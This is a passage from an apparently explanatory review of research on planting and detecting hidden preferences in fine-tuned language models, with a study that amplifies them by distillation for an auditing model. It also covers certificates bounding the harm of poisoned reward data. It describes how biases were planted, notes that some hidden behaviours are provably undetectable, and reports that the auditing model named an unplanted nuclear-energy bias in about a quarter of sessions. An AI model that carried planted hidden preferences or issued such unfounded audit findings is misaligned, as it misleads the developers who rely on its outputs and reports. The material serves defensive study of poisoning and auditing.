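Christian and colleagues used the same relation to treat the difference between two language models as an implicit reward. They found that the log-ratio can be large for junk tokens that neither model would generate, so they multiplied it by the token's average probability under the two models. To test this weighted score, they fine-tuned a Gemma model to use ten authority-related words more often. The score recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried.

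The weighting gives rare targets low scores, though. A word that rises from a probability of 0.01% to 0.1% scores 0.0013, while the 15th-ranked word in the comparison of a Llama model with a Gemma model scored 0.023. Two models from the same base would differ less, so a rare word would stand out more, but changes to common words would still rank first.

### When an auditor reports a bias that nobody planted

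In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) try to amplify a hidden preference before searching for it. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model a preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta. The model named its favourite when asked about animals or sodas and otherwise behaved normally. They then froze the original model's weights and added a small trainable prefix, equivalent to 16 tokens of extra context. They trained the prefix on 5,000 unrelated prompts to reproduce the modified model's output probabilities.

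The prefix is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it copies the most consistent one. Talaei and colleagues' analysis of the owl model supports this explanation. Eight directions of change held 86% of the signal for owls but only 51% of the total difference between the models. A larger add-on had room to also learn the suspect model's tendency to hide the preference.

They measured success with an auditor called Petri, a language model that questions the suspect model and reports any preference it finds. Each figure comes from 30 separate sessions.

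| Model and planted preference | Sessions naming it, suspect model | Sessions naming it, after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, owls | 37% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Fanta | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B, owls | 12% | 40% |
| Qwen3 4B, Fanta | 8% | 47% |

In roughly a quarter of sessions with the owl and Fanta models, however, the auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. In about 60% of those sessions, it was the auditor's only finding. The instructions probably encouraged such reports by telling the auditor that the model had a hidden preference and asking the auditor to identify it.

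A developer who ran 30 sessions and believed any positive result would therefore almost certainly conclude, wrongly, that the model favours nuclear energy, since the chance that at least one session reports it is $1-0.75^{30}$, or 99.98%. Talaei and colleagues instead count how many independent sessions name the same preference. Before distillation, Petri named the real preference, Fanta, in 33% of sessions, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 25% for nuclear energy when there are only 30 sessions. Distillation makes the count more informative by raising the figure for the real preference. A tester could also run the same sessions on the base model. If nuclear energy comes up there just as often, the fine-tuning didn't cause it.

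It isn't clear that the method would work on a poisoned reward model. Talaei and colleagues planted the preferences by training the model to imitate a copy of itself that had a biased instruction in its context, and a trainable prefix is well suited to recovering that kind of change. They warn that poisoned data and triggers may spread their effect over many directions, which may weaken the amplification.

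### Limiting the damage without finding the target

Talaei and colleagues also note that an attacker can plant some hidden behaviours that are provably undetectable. A developer could instead try to obtain a certificate of robustness, which is a proof that a given amount of poison can do only so much harm, whatever its target.

Suppose a program keeps a running average of ratings by moving its estimate a small step towards each new one. An attacker controls 5% of the ratings, and the program rejects any rating more than 2 points from the true average. In the long run, the attacker can shift the average estimate by at most $0.05 \times 2 = 0.1$ points. This bound holds for every strategy, including one that reacts to the current estimate.

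Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, extend this to other learning rules. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $\theta'$ the parameters after one more training step, $z$ the attacker's data point and $\ell(\theta)$ the damage. For any function $\lambda$ that stays bounded, the changes from $\lambda(\theta)$ to $\lambda(\theta')$ average out to zero over a long run, because their sum depends only on where the run starts and ends. Adding them to the damage therefore leaves its long-run average the same, and that average can't exceed the largest single term:

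$$\text{average damage} \;\le\; \max_{\theta,\,z}\;\big\{\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta)\big\}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy. The developer minimizes it over $\lambda$, which standard software can do for simple models.

Bose and colleagues tried this on reward learning with HelpSteer, a public dataset of responses that people rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Their reward model uses BERT, an older language model whose weights stay fixed, to turn each prompt and response into a list of numbers, then learns one weight for each number. The certificate varied considerably with the learning rate and the penalty on large weights, so a developer can use it to choose safer settings. In related tests on image classification, the attacks they tried always did less damage than the certified maximum.

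The calculation works only for a linear model, so it is still far from covering a modern reward model. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. A developer could come close to the linear setting by freezing a trusted language model and training only the final weights $w$ on the purchased data, but nobody seems to have measured how much this would reduce accuracy.

The choice of $\ell$ also matters. For classifiers, the paper defines the damage as the error on a distribution that the developer must specify, which in the image tests was the ordinary data. A bound on that average has the same weakness as clean accuracy. A bound on how far the weights can shift would be more useful. If poisoning can move $w$ by a distance of at most $\Delta$, the margin between any two responses changes by at most $\Delta\,\lVert h_a - h_b\rVert$, where $h_a$ and $h_b$ are their hidden states.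 This limits the largest error for every target at once.

Other certificates cover reinforcement learning when an attacker tampers directly with its data or rewards. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets a lower limit on the total reward that a policy will earn after an attack of a given size. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) identifies the problems in which an attacker can force a chosen policy with little tampering and those whose structure makes them resistant. It again assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Neither paper deals with poisoned preference labels.

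A cruder guarantee holds for reward models of any size. The developer divides the annotators into 11 groups, trains a separate reward model on each group's pairs, puts the margins on a common scale and uses the median of the 11. Five dishonest annotators can corrupt at most five of the models, so the median lies between the lowest and highest margins of the clean models. However, each model learns from only an eleventh of the data, and the guarantee no longer holds if the attacker runs the labelling platform and can alter pairs in every group.
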